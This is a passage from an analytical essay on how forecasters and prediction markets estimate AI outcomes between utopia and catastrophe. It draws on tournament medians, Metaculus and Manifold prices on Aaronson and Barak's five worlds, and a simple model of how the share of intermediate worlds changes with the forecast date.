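Better conversations might not have resolved the disagreement about AI, because some of it is probably about how fragile civilisation is in general. People who gave AI a high risk also tended to give high risks to pandemics and nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute later ran a study entirely about AI with 22 concerned and sceptical participants, and the concerned group still put the risk at 20% while the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

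### Whether the money or the participants skewed the results

Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, which might have tempted forecasters to give low numbers. Astral Codex Ten wasn't convinced by this objection, partly because most of the money was for other things. Humanity's survival to 2100 would also be only weak evidence of who was right. It would favour a forecaster who gave extinction a 0.38% chance over one who gave it 3% by a factor of only about 1.03 (0.9962 divided by 0.97), so forecasters had hardly any credit to gain by lowering their estimates.

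Reciprocal scoring measured how well participants predicted other people's forecasts. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the probability of AI extinction at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts, just five people, put it at 0.24%. If people who are better at predicting others' forecasts are also better at predicting the future, the true risk may be lower than the main medians suggest. Hadshar mentions evidence that the two skills are related over short periods, but whether this holds over decades is unknown. Superforecasters scored better than experts overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; they were no better than experts at predicting experts. This advantage may reflect familiarity more than insight, since superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

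Selection is a bigger problem, especially for the experts. The organisers advertised on a forum for effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. In the notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, they asked those interested to answer questions about their views on existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often, at 51% compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter suspected that experts who sign up for such a strange project are unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone.

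This doesn't mean the experts' number is too high. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. But concern may have led people to learn about AI safety, just as it may have led some AI Impacts respondents to think more about AI. McCluskey, who saw only a small part of the tournament, complained that he noticed nobody in that part with substantial knowledge of machine learning.

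These objections matter more for the probability of catastrophe than for the probability of avoiding it. The chance of avoiding catastrophe would still be about 89% if the superforecasters' 2.13% risk estimate were five times too low, and 99.8% if it were ten times too high.

### How the short-range AI forecasts fared

By mid-2025, the answers to some of the tournament's questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers 38 of them, out of a total of 172 (apparently counting each date separately). Both groups had badly underestimated AI. This is how much probability they gave to the results that AI systems actually achieved:

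| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached gold level at the olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance. One such miss could be chance, but they underestimated AI progress on all four questions. They also underestimated training costs. Their median forecast for the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, but GPT-4 cost $63 million to train, according to a 2023 leak.

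The experts gave the four AI results two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. Machines removed about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Individual forecasters in both groups also did no better than they would have by simply predicting no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen.

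Forecasters' failure to predict the olympiad result is little reason to distrust their extinction estimates. That error was about what AI can do, and most superforecasters already expected AGI by 2100. If all of their 2.13% risk of catastrophe comes from worlds with AGI, raising the chance of AGI from 74.8% to 100% would increase the risk only to about 2.8%. The olympiad result can't settle the groups' main disagreement, which is about what happens after AGI arrives.

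The miss could still matter indirectly. If AGI arrives sooner, there is less time to make it safe. McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement over whether AI will have a big impact came from different views of how powerful it will become this century, and someone can expect AGI while still underestimating its power. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that people can expect human-level AI to take a long time without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, because they may think benchmarks reveal little about how close it is. Such people have no reason to change their minds when a score jumps. When the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, most kept their forecasts.

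The institute also checked whether accurate forecasters worry more or less about existential risk than inaccurate ones. The correlations were all close to zero, so the results so far favour neither the 0.38% estimate nor the 3% estimate.

The superforecasters' low figure for explosive growth is probably less reliable than their figure for extinction, because it depends more directly on how capable AI becomes. If they had given growth above 15% a 30% chance instead of 2.75%, the minimum probability of a world with AGI but neither explosive growth nor an AI catastrophe would fall from 70% to about 43%.

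## What prediction platforms say about named AI worlds

Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated the probability of catastrophe but did not divide up the remaining 98%. On two forecasting websites, people have covered the full range of outcomes by giving probabilities to Aaronson and Barak's five worlds. Civilisation recognisably continues in three of these, AI-Fizzle, Futurama and AI-Dystopia, so their combined probability is a rough estimate of the chance of a future between utopia and catastrophe.

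### Five worlds by 2050

Metaculus asks its users for probabilities and combines them into a "community prediction". Its question on the five worlds, Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), closes at the end of 2049. By July 2025, 230 people had answered:

| World | Community prediction | Medians that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 11.8% | 10% |
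| Futurama | 27.1% | 23% |
| AI-Dystopia | 24.7% | 21% |
| Singularia | 20% | 17% |
| Paperclipalypse | 16.5% | 14% |
| Middle three added | 63.6% | 54% |
| All five added | 100.1% | 85% |

The *Metaculus FAQ* explains how the platform combines forecasts. Metaculus keeps each person's latest forecast, numbers these from oldest to newest, and gives the *n*th a weight of e^√n. It then takes the weighted median, the value with half of the total weight on either side. Recent forecasts count for much more than old ones. With 220 forecasts, the newest 25 carry about 60% of the weight.

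Five medians need not total 100%, but the published figures do, apart from rounding, so Metaculus presumably scales them up. The right-hand column shows the medians before scaling, as inferred from the published figures. These are whole numbers that total 85%, and dividing each by that total gives all five published figures to the decimal place, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

As with the AI Impacts medians, scaling the probabilities to total 100% probably overstates the chance of a middle outcome. If all 15 missing percentage points went to Singularia and Paperclipalypse, the middle would get 54% instead of 63.6%.

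Forecasts about extinction can be very skewed. On Metaculus' question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?*, the median of 44 forecasters was 1% and the mean was 19.1%. For the mean to be that high, the more worried half must have averaged at least 37%. The 1% is also hard to reconcile with the 16.5% for Paperclipalypse, because if AI wiped out humanity by 2050, the population would be below 5,000 before 2100. Different people answered the two questions, and when opinions are this divided, a small change in who answers can change the median a lot.

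The total for the three middle worlds has also shifted. When 195 people had answered, Metaculus put the middle at 79.5%, including 29.5% for AI-Fizzle, and Paperclipalypse at 7.7%. By the time 220 had answered, the middle had fallen to 62%, including 12% for AI-Fizzle, and Paperclipalypse had risen to 18.1%. Progress in AI may have made a fizzle look less likely. But a few newcomers with different views could also have caused the change, because on a question with *N* forecasters, about √*N* new or revised forecasts are enough to move the community prediction substantially, or about 14 when there are 195 forecasters.

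Some of the older forecasts may also be out of date. By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast if its author hasn't reaffirmed it within 10% of the question's lifetime, which is about two years and seven months for a question that stays open for 26 years.

### Two markets that run to 2150

Manifold is a prediction market where people bet with play money called mana (Ṁ). A share in Futurama pays Ṁ1 if the market resolves to Futurama and nothing otherwise, so anyone who gives Futurama a 40% chance should be willing to buy below Ṁ0.40. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, so a price of Ṁ0.36 serves as a probability of 36%. People who bet more have more influence on Manifold, whereas Metaculus counts bold and hesitant forecasters equally.

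Manifold's *Which AI future will we get?* has until 2150 to resolve. These were its prices at four points, in order of how many people had traded:

| World | September 2024 (44 traders) | January 2025 (51) | Early 2025 (55) | May 2025 (69) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 5% | 20% | 0.7% | 6% |
| Futurama | 18% | 22% | 38% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 31% | 9% | 18% | 9% |
| Singularia | 23% | 33% | 34% | 19% |
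| Paperclipalypse | 22% | 16% | 9% | 30% |
| Middle three added | 54% | 51% | 57% | 51% |

The combined probability of the worlds between utopia and catastrophe stays between 51% and 57%, while the probabilities of individual worlds vary much more. Manifold traders rated AI-Dystopia the most likely world in September 2024 and the least likely four months later.

Very little money can cause such swings. On Manifold, AI-Fizzle fell from 20% in January 2025 to 0.7% as four more people joined the market and total trading grew by Ṁ351, about a third of the Ṁ1,000 that the site gives new users. One trader, who bet Ṁ4, complained that 1.2% was far too low for AI-Fizzle because nobody should be that sure a technology won't arrive a couple of decades late.

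The steadiness of the total is weaker evidence than it looks, because a trader who sells AI-Dystopia to buy Futurama changes both prices but does not change the middle's total. Three of the five worlds are also in the middle, so someone with no idea what to expect who gave each world 20% would give the middle 60%. Every Manifold total and both of the later Metaculus totals are within ten points of that. The totals may therefore reflect how Aaronson and Barak divided their list as much as anything forecasters know about AI.

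A second Manifold market, *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*, covers nearly the same question. With 77 traders, it had Singularia at 38%, Futurama at 36%, AI-Fizzle at 10%, AI-Dystopia at 9% and Paperclipalypse at 7%. The three middle outcomes (Futurama, AI-Fizzle and AI-Dystopia) total 55%, up from 50% when the market had 73 traders. Probabilities for the middle outcomes are similar in the two markets, but the latest probability of extinction is 30% in the first and 7% in the second.

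### Why nobody closes the gap

When two ordinary markets disagree this much, a trader can profit by betting in both. They could buy a Paperclipalypse share for Ṁ0.07 in the second market and bet against Paperclipalypse for Ṁ0.70 in the first. If both markets resolve the same way, exactly one of these bets pays Ṁ1, a gain of about 30% on the Ṁ0.77 spent.

But the trader might have to wait 125 years, which would reduce the return to about 0.2% a year. One trader pointed out the duplicate market in case anybody "cares about arbitrage in 120 years". The second market's creator admits that 2150, like Metaculus' 2050, is too late for profit-seeking bets.

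Traders can make money more quickly by selling their shares to somebody else. When a user asked what the point of betting was, another answered that the perceived probability might rise. Someone who buys Singularia for that reason is predicting what later traders will think, and those traders may be doing the same. A determined enthusiast can also move the price, and it may be a long time before anyone has a reason to correct it. One purchase of Ṁ2,000 made up about a fifth of all the trading in the second market.

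As in the tournament, nobody would be around to collect on a winning bet on extinction, such as Paperclipalypse. Traders who only want mana they can use therefore have reason to ignore extinction and divide their money among the other worlds. Suppose a trader gives extinction 20%, the middle 50% and Singularia 30%. If she ignores extinction, the most she should pay is Ṁ0.625 for a set of shares covering the middle and Ṁ0.375 for Singularia, because those are her probabilities if humanity survives. If everyone traded like her, the market would overstate the chances of both.

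The 30% price for Paperclipalypse suggests that many traders bet on extinction even though they couldn't collect if it happened. They may be betting to make a point, or hoping to sell their shares to someone more frightened. Metaculus users have no shares to sell, but they also wouldn't receive a score for correctly predicting extinction.

### Who decides which world it is

The creator of the first Manifold market will decide the result himself. He calls it "as much an opinion poll as a prediction market" and plans to use the market's prices as a guide unless he thinks they are mistaken or manipulated. Insofar as he follows them, traders win by agreeing with the crowd. The second market's result will depend on the opinions of whoever moderates Manifold in 2150.

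Metaculus leaves it to its administrators to decide which outcome occurred. Its FAQ says that questions should concern objective facts, not opinion, and rejects "When will the United States collapse?" as too vague. Choosing between Futurama and AI-Dystopia seems at least as hard, because it depends partly on who is judging. If the facts are clear but the question isn't, the administrators can annul it, and nobody gets a score. A forecaster might reasonably expect an annulment here but can't assign it a probability, because the probabilities of the five outcomes must total 100%.

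Traders have raised many cases that the definitions of the five worlds don't settle. One asked whether AI-Fizzle covers a world that never builds superintelligence because a world war interrupts the work. Another asked which world would apply if there were several AI gods and only some were benevolent. A third asked whether the "great harm" in AI-Dystopia starts at a super-addictive TikTok or at a narrow escape from extinction. One trader thought the first market would probably never resolve, because models will keep improving and nobody will be able to say when the AI future began. That sounds a lot like muddling through, but to bet on it he would have to guess which of the five worlds the market's creator would choose.

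The first market's creator may split the result in a borderline case. If he judged the world to be 60% Futurama and 40% AI-Dystopia, a Futurama share would pay Ṁ0.60 and an AI-Dystopia share Ṁ0.40. If none of the named worlds fits, he will choose the closest.

The order of events could matter more than any of these cases. The Metaculus FAQ apparently uses this question as an example, and explains that it resolves to whichever scenario occurs first. Taken literally, that rule favours the middle scenarios. If AI spent the 2030s as a useful tool that transformed medicine and industry, then escaped human control in 2045 and killed everyone, the question should resolve to Futurama, because that came first. AI-Fizzle is harder to judge, because a slump that looks final in 2032 could end with a breakthrough in 2040. The Manifold markets run for another century and don't have this rule, so their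 traders also have to consider what comes after Futurama.

Some markets about AI risk resolve on a published number. In a 2024 Manifold market, traders bet on the median probability that respondents to a future AI Impacts survey would give to "extremely bad" outcomes. But the survey words the question in several ways, and a trader had to ask which wording counted. The result will also measure only how likely researchers think such outcomes are, not how likely they actually are.

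### Twenty-nine people and a 59.6% chance of disaster

A forecast on one of these platforms can look authoritative even when few people contributed to it. On Metaculus' *How likely do you think it is that overall, the impact of…*, 29 forecasters gave a 59.6% chance that high-level machine intelligence (machines better and cheaper than human workers) will be "extremely negative for humanity in the long run". AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers a very similar question in 2023, and their average answer was 9%.

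AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) describes the survey that the Metaculus item comes from. The survey asked 421 people to forecast benchmark scores, company revenues and other things that the organisers could check at the end of 2025. The question about HLMI was instead an optional background question, meant to show what sort of people had answered, and it has no test for what counts as "extremely negative". Its results are an opinion poll, though their appearance on a forecasting platform makes them look like a prediction.

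The survey's respondents were unusually worried. Epoch AI reports that most found it through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts, and that three quarters gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. The 29 people who answered on Metaculus may have been even more worried. The Metaculus figure was 60% in its *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* when only three people had answered, and it had barely moved since. With only 29 forecasters and Metaculus' weighting, five or six new answers could change it substantially.

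A student group at Harvard asked its members the same question in February 2025. Six people answered in the eight days it was open. Metaculus gives their combined forecast as 71%, with a range of 5% to 85%. The question is due to resolve in 2100.

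## How the share of intermediate worlds depends on the date

The Metaculus question on the five AI worlds runs to 2050, while the Manifold markets on the same worlds run to 2150. A forecaster could reasonably give the three middle worlds quite different probabilities on the two sites, because a world that is still middling in 2050 has another century to become something else. Extinction is permanent, so its probability can only rise as the date gets later, which lowers the probability of the other outcomes combined.

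### Three dates in one tournament

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Hadshar reports these medians:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humans within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
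| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Both groups thought AI would almost certainly not cause a catastrophe by 2030. Hardly anyone expects utopia by then either, so intermediate worlds have nearly all the probability. By 2100 the risk of catastrophe is much higher, and there are seventy more years in which utopia could develop. Predicting an intermediate world in 2030 is therefore a much weaker claim than predicting one in 2100.

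The three periods are 8, 20 and 50 years long, so the totals don't show directly when the danger is greatest. Converting them into yearly rates does. Each rate below is the approximate chance of a catastrophe in any one year, given that none has happened yet:

| Period | AI, superforecasters | AI, AI experts | Nuclear war, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2030 | 0.001% | 0.04% | 0.06% |
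| 2030–2050 | 0.036% | 0.24% | 0.07% |
| 2050–2100 | 0.028% | 0.15% | 0.04% |

The rate for nuclear war hardly changes. The rate for AI rises about thirtyfold after 2030 among superforecasters and fivefold among experts, presumably because they expected much more capable systems by then. It then falls somewhat after 2050, but I wouldn't rely on that fall, because the rate keeps rising among the superforecasters and experts who were best at predicting other people's answers. All of these rates are also only approximate, because they come from subtracting medians.

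The superforecasters' medians imply that extinction would result from about 1% of AI catastrophes before 2030, 4% of those before 2050 and 18% of those before 2100. They apparently thought an early AI catastrophe would almost always leave many survivors. If only extinction counts as worse than an intermediate world, superforecasters saw almost no chance that AI would lead to a worse one before 2050.

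### A model with two exits

A simple model shows how much the date can matter. Suppose the world is now in the middle, and each year it has a small chance *a* of moving to lasting success and a small chance *b* of moving to lasting disaster. If those rates never change, the probability that it is still in the middle after *t* years is:

M(t) = exp(−(a + b)t)

This formula has the same form as the one for radioactive decay. A fraction a/(a + b) of the probability that has left the middle has gone to success, and b/(a + b) has gone to disaster. Almost all of the probability eventually leaves the middle, so these fractions are also the long-run probabilities of success and disaster.

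Here are three imaginary forecasters, counting from 2026:

| Yearly rates | Middle in 2050 | Middle in 2100 | Middle after 1,000 years | Disaster by 2100 | Final split, success to disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5%, b = 0.5% | 79% | 48% | 0.005% | 26% | 50 to 50 |
| a = 0.9%, b = 0.1% | 79% | 48% | 0.005% | 5% | 90 to 10 |
| a = 0.05%, b = 0.05% | 98% | 93% | 37% | 4% | 50 to 50 |

The forecasters in the last two rows would report almost the same p(doom) for 2100. But one thinks there is about an even chance that the world will have left the middle by then, while the other thinks it will almost certainly still be there. The one with the lower p(doom) for 2100 also gives disaster a higher chance in the long run, 50% compared with the other's 10%.

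So an intermediate world can be the most likely outcome at every date people normally forecast and still have almost no chance of being permanent. The first forecaster's beliefs imply that an intermediate world is likely in 2050 and unlikely in 3026.

The tournament can test half of this model, because it has data on disaster but none on lasting success. The superforecasters' 2.13% covers 78 years. If the same yearly rate continued, the chance of at least one AI catastrophe in 1,000 years would be:

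1 − (1 − 0.0213)^(1000/78) ≈ 24%

That is a lot for superforecasters, who are known for thinking AI is fairly safe. Whether they would accept it depends on whether they expect the rate to stay the same.

### Twenty-two people and a thousand years

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, asked 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants about longer periods. The organisers chose sceptics who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, nine of whom were superforecasters. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%.

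For eight weeks the two groups read background material, argued on a forum and held video calls in which people had to summarise their opponents' views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of this small convergence was due to the news, as three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited the way governments and the public were responding to AI.

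At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. On that question the groups were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. But the outcome had changed along with the period:

- **Existential catastrophe** meant extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years.
- **Severe harm** (a label for the broader set) meant that AI causes extinction, cuts the population to less than half its 2023 level, or brings well-being in the median country below 4 out of 10. The median country in 2020–2022 was Bolivia, at about 5.7.

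Fortunately, the organisers also asked about severe harm by 2100, which makes it possible to change one thing at a time:

| Outcome | Sceptics | Concerned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 20 points |
| Severe harm by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 27 points |
| Severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 10 points |

Broadening the outcome raises the sceptics' estimate more than sixtyfold, while extending the period only quadruples it. In relative terms, the broader definition therefore brings the groups together more than the longer period does. In percentage points, however, the broader definition widens the gap from 20 to 27, and only the longer period narrows it, to 10. Both measures are valid, but it would be misleading to quote only the first and last rows and attribute all of the agreement to the longer period.

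What the sceptics count as severe harm also overlaps considerably with the intermediate worlds. Judging by their medians for separate outcomes, about 6.5 of the 7.6 percentage points they give to severe harm by 2100 are for worlds where most people are alive but miserable, for example under global surveillance. The tournament's definition of catastrophe would exclude those worlds.

### Neither group believed in a constant rate

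Severe harm is defined the same way at both dates, so it provides a fair test of the constant-rate assumption. At a constant rate, the sceptics' 7.6% by 2100 would grow to about 64% after 1,000 years, and the concerned group's 35% to more than 99%. The sceptics actually answered 30%, and the concerned group 40%.

Rosenberg and colleagues also give the medians for each period:

| When severe harm first happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
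|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100–2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200–3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

The sceptics' column totals almost 110% because these are medians, but the difference in timing is too big for that to explain. For the concerned group, the yearly rate falls from roughly 0.6% this century to 0.05% in the next and 0.002% after that. The concerned group thought that a civilisation that got through this century would be nearly safe. The sceptics' rate rises slightly, from about 0.10% this century to 0.14% in the 22nd, before falling to about 0.03%.

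The tournament's follow-up survey, which assumed AGI by 2070, had a similar pattern. The AI experts expected nearly all of the extinction risk up to 2200 to fall before 2100, while the superforecasters expected most of it to fall in the 22nd century.

The 24% extrapolated from the tournament forecast is close to the sceptics' 30% mostly by coincidence, because the first figure is about mass death and the second includes widespread misery. If the sceptics' rates for mass death also fall after 2200, 24% is too high.

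The exact numbers deserve little weight. The organisers picked 22 people because they disagreed, so the medians don't represent any wider population. Many participants also said they had little confidence in forecasts this far ahead, and one sceptic called them "very unreliable". The forecasts are better evidence of how each group expects the probabilities to change with the date than of the probabilities themselves.

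### What the two groups expected in 2100

The same survey has something that most studies of AI risk lack, which is a set of outcomes by 2100 that includes the middle. "Powerful AI" here means AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The forecasts assume that nothing other than AI causes extinction. Adding together the routes to extinction, and the two routes to very low well-being, gives:

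| Outcome by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction | 0.06% | 15.5% |
| AI more than halves the population, without extinction | 1% | 5% |
| Powerful AI in use, well-being above 8 | 13.5% | 38% |
| Powerful AI in use, well-being from 4 to 8 | 25.5% | 10% |
| Powerful AI in use, well-being below 4 | 6.5% | 3% |
| Powerful AI exists but people don't use it widely | 20.4% | 4% |
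| No powerful AI | 10% | 12% |
| Other | 1% | 4% |
| Total of medians | 78% | 91.5% |

The concerned participants thought both very good and very bad outcomes were more likely than the sceptics did. They gave almost three times as much probability to well-being above 8, a level that Finland, the happiest country in the 2023 World Happiness Report, did not reach.

If the four rows from "well-being from 4 to 8" to "No powerful AI" count as intermediate, the sceptics give intermediate worlds a probability of about 62% and the concerned group gives them about 29%. These totals are rough because the sceptics' medians add up to 22 points less than 100%. The boundaries are also debatable, since a world without powerful AI could be wonderful in 2100, and a world that scores above 8 could fall far short of the best possible. But the difference between the groups is large enough that it would remain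 after a fair amount of reclassification.

Both groups thought powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. They disagreed about what would happen after it arrived. Asked when AI would displace humans "as the primary force that determines what happens in the future", with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. Three sceptics answered "never".

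So the typical sceptic pictured people running the world alongside powerful AI for something like 350 years. The futures sceptics described are mostly long-lasting intermediate worlds. In interviews and written comments, they said that a long tail of important tasks might still need humans, that robots would lag behind software, and that societies might decide not to deploy what they had built. Some expected humans and AI to merge gradually, which didn't really fit the survey's categories.

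Displacement by AI could still lead to an intermediate world, though. Some participants didn't regard displacement as a bad outcome, and a world run by AI could be mediocre.

### How little a few quiet years will show

The participants spent much of the study looking for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would shift their estimates of the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would reduce the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to about 21.5 on average.

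The effect is small partly because the more likely answer, "no", would change estimates less. The median sceptic put the chance of a "yes" at 1% and the median concerned participant at 25%. A "no" would lower the median concerned participant's risk estimate only from 25% to about 23%. A "yes" would raise the median sceptic's risk estimate tenfold, to 1%, still far below the concerned group's.

The two-exit model gives a more general reason why muddling through to 2030 would be very weak evidence that the world can muddle through to 2100, unless people also learn something about why nothing happened. Suppose one person thinks the world has a 1% chance of leaving the middle each year, and another thinks the chance is 0.1%. The first person gives the world a 96% chance of staying in the middle for four years, and the second gives it 99.6%. If it does stay there, that favours the second person's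 estimate by a factor of only about 1.04.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study argued about how much weight to give precedent. One suggested that sceptics can point out that no technology has ever come close to killing everyone, while concerned people need a longer argument to explain why the future will be different. Another agreed but thought this was no excuse, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and this one had failed to persuade people with good forecasting records.

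I think the second reader is right that the failure to persuade is evidence. But precedent is a good guide to the yearly rates only if they stay roughly the same, and the two groups disagree about whether AGI would change them.

### If the rates peak around AGI

When the rates vary, the middle's share depends on their running total:

M(t) = exp(−[sum of a + b over all the years up to t])

Suppose a + b is normally 0.2% a year but jumps to 5% a year from 2040 to 2060, when AGI arrives and societies have to adapt to it. Starting from 2026, the middle still has about 97% of the probability in 2040, but only 59% in 2050 and 36% in 2060, after which it declines slowly to 33% in 2100. A forecast for 2039 would therefore make the middle look almost certain, even though it is less likely than not by 2060.

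Nobody knows when the peak will come, and forecasts of when AGI will arrive span decades. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of its expert panel in April and May 2026, the experts gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If AGI arrives, their median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Multiplying the experts' conditional chances by 80% gives the overall probabilities in the table below. Suppose someone accepts these and also thinks that half of all worlds with AGI leave the middle exactly ten years after it arrives, and that nothing else ever ends an intermediate world:

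| AGI has arrived by | Probability | Middle's share ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% | 90% |
| 2050 | 40% | 80% |
| 2065 | 60% | 70% |
| 2100 | 80% | 60% |

In this example, every future that leaves the middle does so all at once, but the forecast probability of an intermediate world declines gradually over more than sixty years. Smooth probabilities therefore don't mean that the forecaster expects smooth change. For the same reason, each tournament participant may expect a much sharper peak in the actual course of events than the tournament's rates show.

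When people make the forecast also matters. The institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters to rate AI's impact in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, and asked again nine months later. The average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. If people now expect larger effects sooner, the tournament's 2022 forecasts may put the peak too late.

A peak around AGI could also come from a jump in the rate of lasting success, not in danger. Participants in the 2023 study considered whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The concerned group's median probability for such growth was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, but both groups were divided internally over how it would affect the risk of existential catastrophe. Ten of the 22 thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four saw no connection.

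Two concerned participants, whom the report calls Vincent and Stella, show how far apart these views can be. Vincent put the risk at 60% with explosive growth and about 14% without it, because such growth would mean that AI had become very powerful. Stella put it at 1% with explosive growth and about 20% without it. The definition of explosive growth excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so she took the growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful systems. In the model's terms, explosive growth raises *b* for Vincent and lowers it for Stella, so they could agree on when the middle is likely to end and still expect opposite endings.

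### If a mediocre state can last

In the model so far, only success and disaster are permanent, so the share of intermediate worlds eventually shrinks toward zero if the rates stay constant. But a mediocre state might also be permanent, as in a comfortable version of Bostrom's plateauing.

Suppose the world also has a yearly chance *c* of settling into a permanently mediocre state. The middle's final share is then c/(a + b + c) instead of zero. With a = b = 0.5% and c = 0.25%, this is what happens:

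| Years from now | Middle, if it can't become permanent | Middle, if it can |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 79% | 79% |
| 74 | 48% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 20% |

The two versions differ by only four percentage points in 2100, so forecasts that stop there, as most do, are nearly useless for telling whether a forecaster believes in a permanent intermediate world.

Intermediate worlds can also persist if disasters are temporary. Some sceptics in the 2023 study imagined AI causing a collapse from which humanity recovers. Suppose collapses happen at a rate of 0.5% a year, recovery takes 100 years on average, and the world never reaches lasting success. The world would then spend about two thirds of its time in an intermediate state for as long as this pattern continued. Under the tournament's definition, each sufficiently deadly collapse would count as a catastrophe even if humanity later recovered.

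Bostrom argued in an earlier essay, *The Future of Humanity* (2009), that intermediate worlds become less likely the further ahead we look. He divided possible futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and a "posthuman" condition. Either a population above a trillion or a life expectancy above 500 years would count as posthuman. The later the date, the more likely it is that humanity will already have gone extinct or become posthuman at some point, so a history of only plateaus and collapses becomes less likely.

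Baum, Armstrong and colleagues similarly argued in *Long-term trajectories of human civilization* (2019) that civilisation was unlikely to stay much as it is into the distant future, not least because astronomical changes will eventually make Earth uninhabitable.

The astronomical part of this argument is hard to dispute but has almost no bearing on the next thousand years, since the Sun will take something like a billion years to make Earth too hot. Over shorter periods, the result depends on whether the yearly rates fall. If a + b starts at 1% and halves every 50 years, perhaps because institutions get better at handling AI, the middle still has 63% in 2100, and its share keeps shrinking but never falls below about 49%.

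A future can also depart from the status quo and still fall between utopia and catastrophe. A civilisation of a trillion people who live for 500 years would be posthuman by Bostrom's test, but it could still be unjust, badly governed or slightly disappointing. His argument gives good reason to doubt that life will stay recognisable for thousands of years, but much less reason to think that whatever replaces it will be either excellent or terrible.

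## The case that muddling through is the most likely outcome

Many people who expect neither utopia nor extinction say that society will most likely muddle through. They could mean that this is more probable than any other kind of future, or more probable than all the others combined. A forecaster who gives muddling through 40%, utopia 35% and catastrophe 25% thinks it is the most likely of the three but that it probably won't happen.

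### Most likely, or more likely than not

Which future comes out as most likely depends on how the forecaster groups them. Suppose she divides her 40% into three parts:

| Future | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI disappoints | 12% |
| Large benefits, recognisable civilisation | 18% |
| Lasting harm short of catastrophe | 10% |
| Utopia | 35% |
| Catastrophe | 25% |

The leading outcome depends on how she groups the rows, even though her expectations stay the same. If she merges the top three rows, the middle leads with 40%. If she keeps all five separate, utopia leads with 35%. If she merges utopia with the large benefits, good futures lead with 53%. Grouping also affected which outcome led in the forecasts of Manifold's traders in January 2025. They rated Singularia the most likely of Aaronson and Barak's five worlds, but gave the three intermediate worlds just over half of the probability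 combined.

If the middle has more than half the probability, say 51%, it stays the most likely outcome however the other futures are split or merged. Moving the boundary between the middle and another future can still change the 51%.

Even then, the 51% may include futures that nobody would call muddling through, such as a lasting surveillance state.

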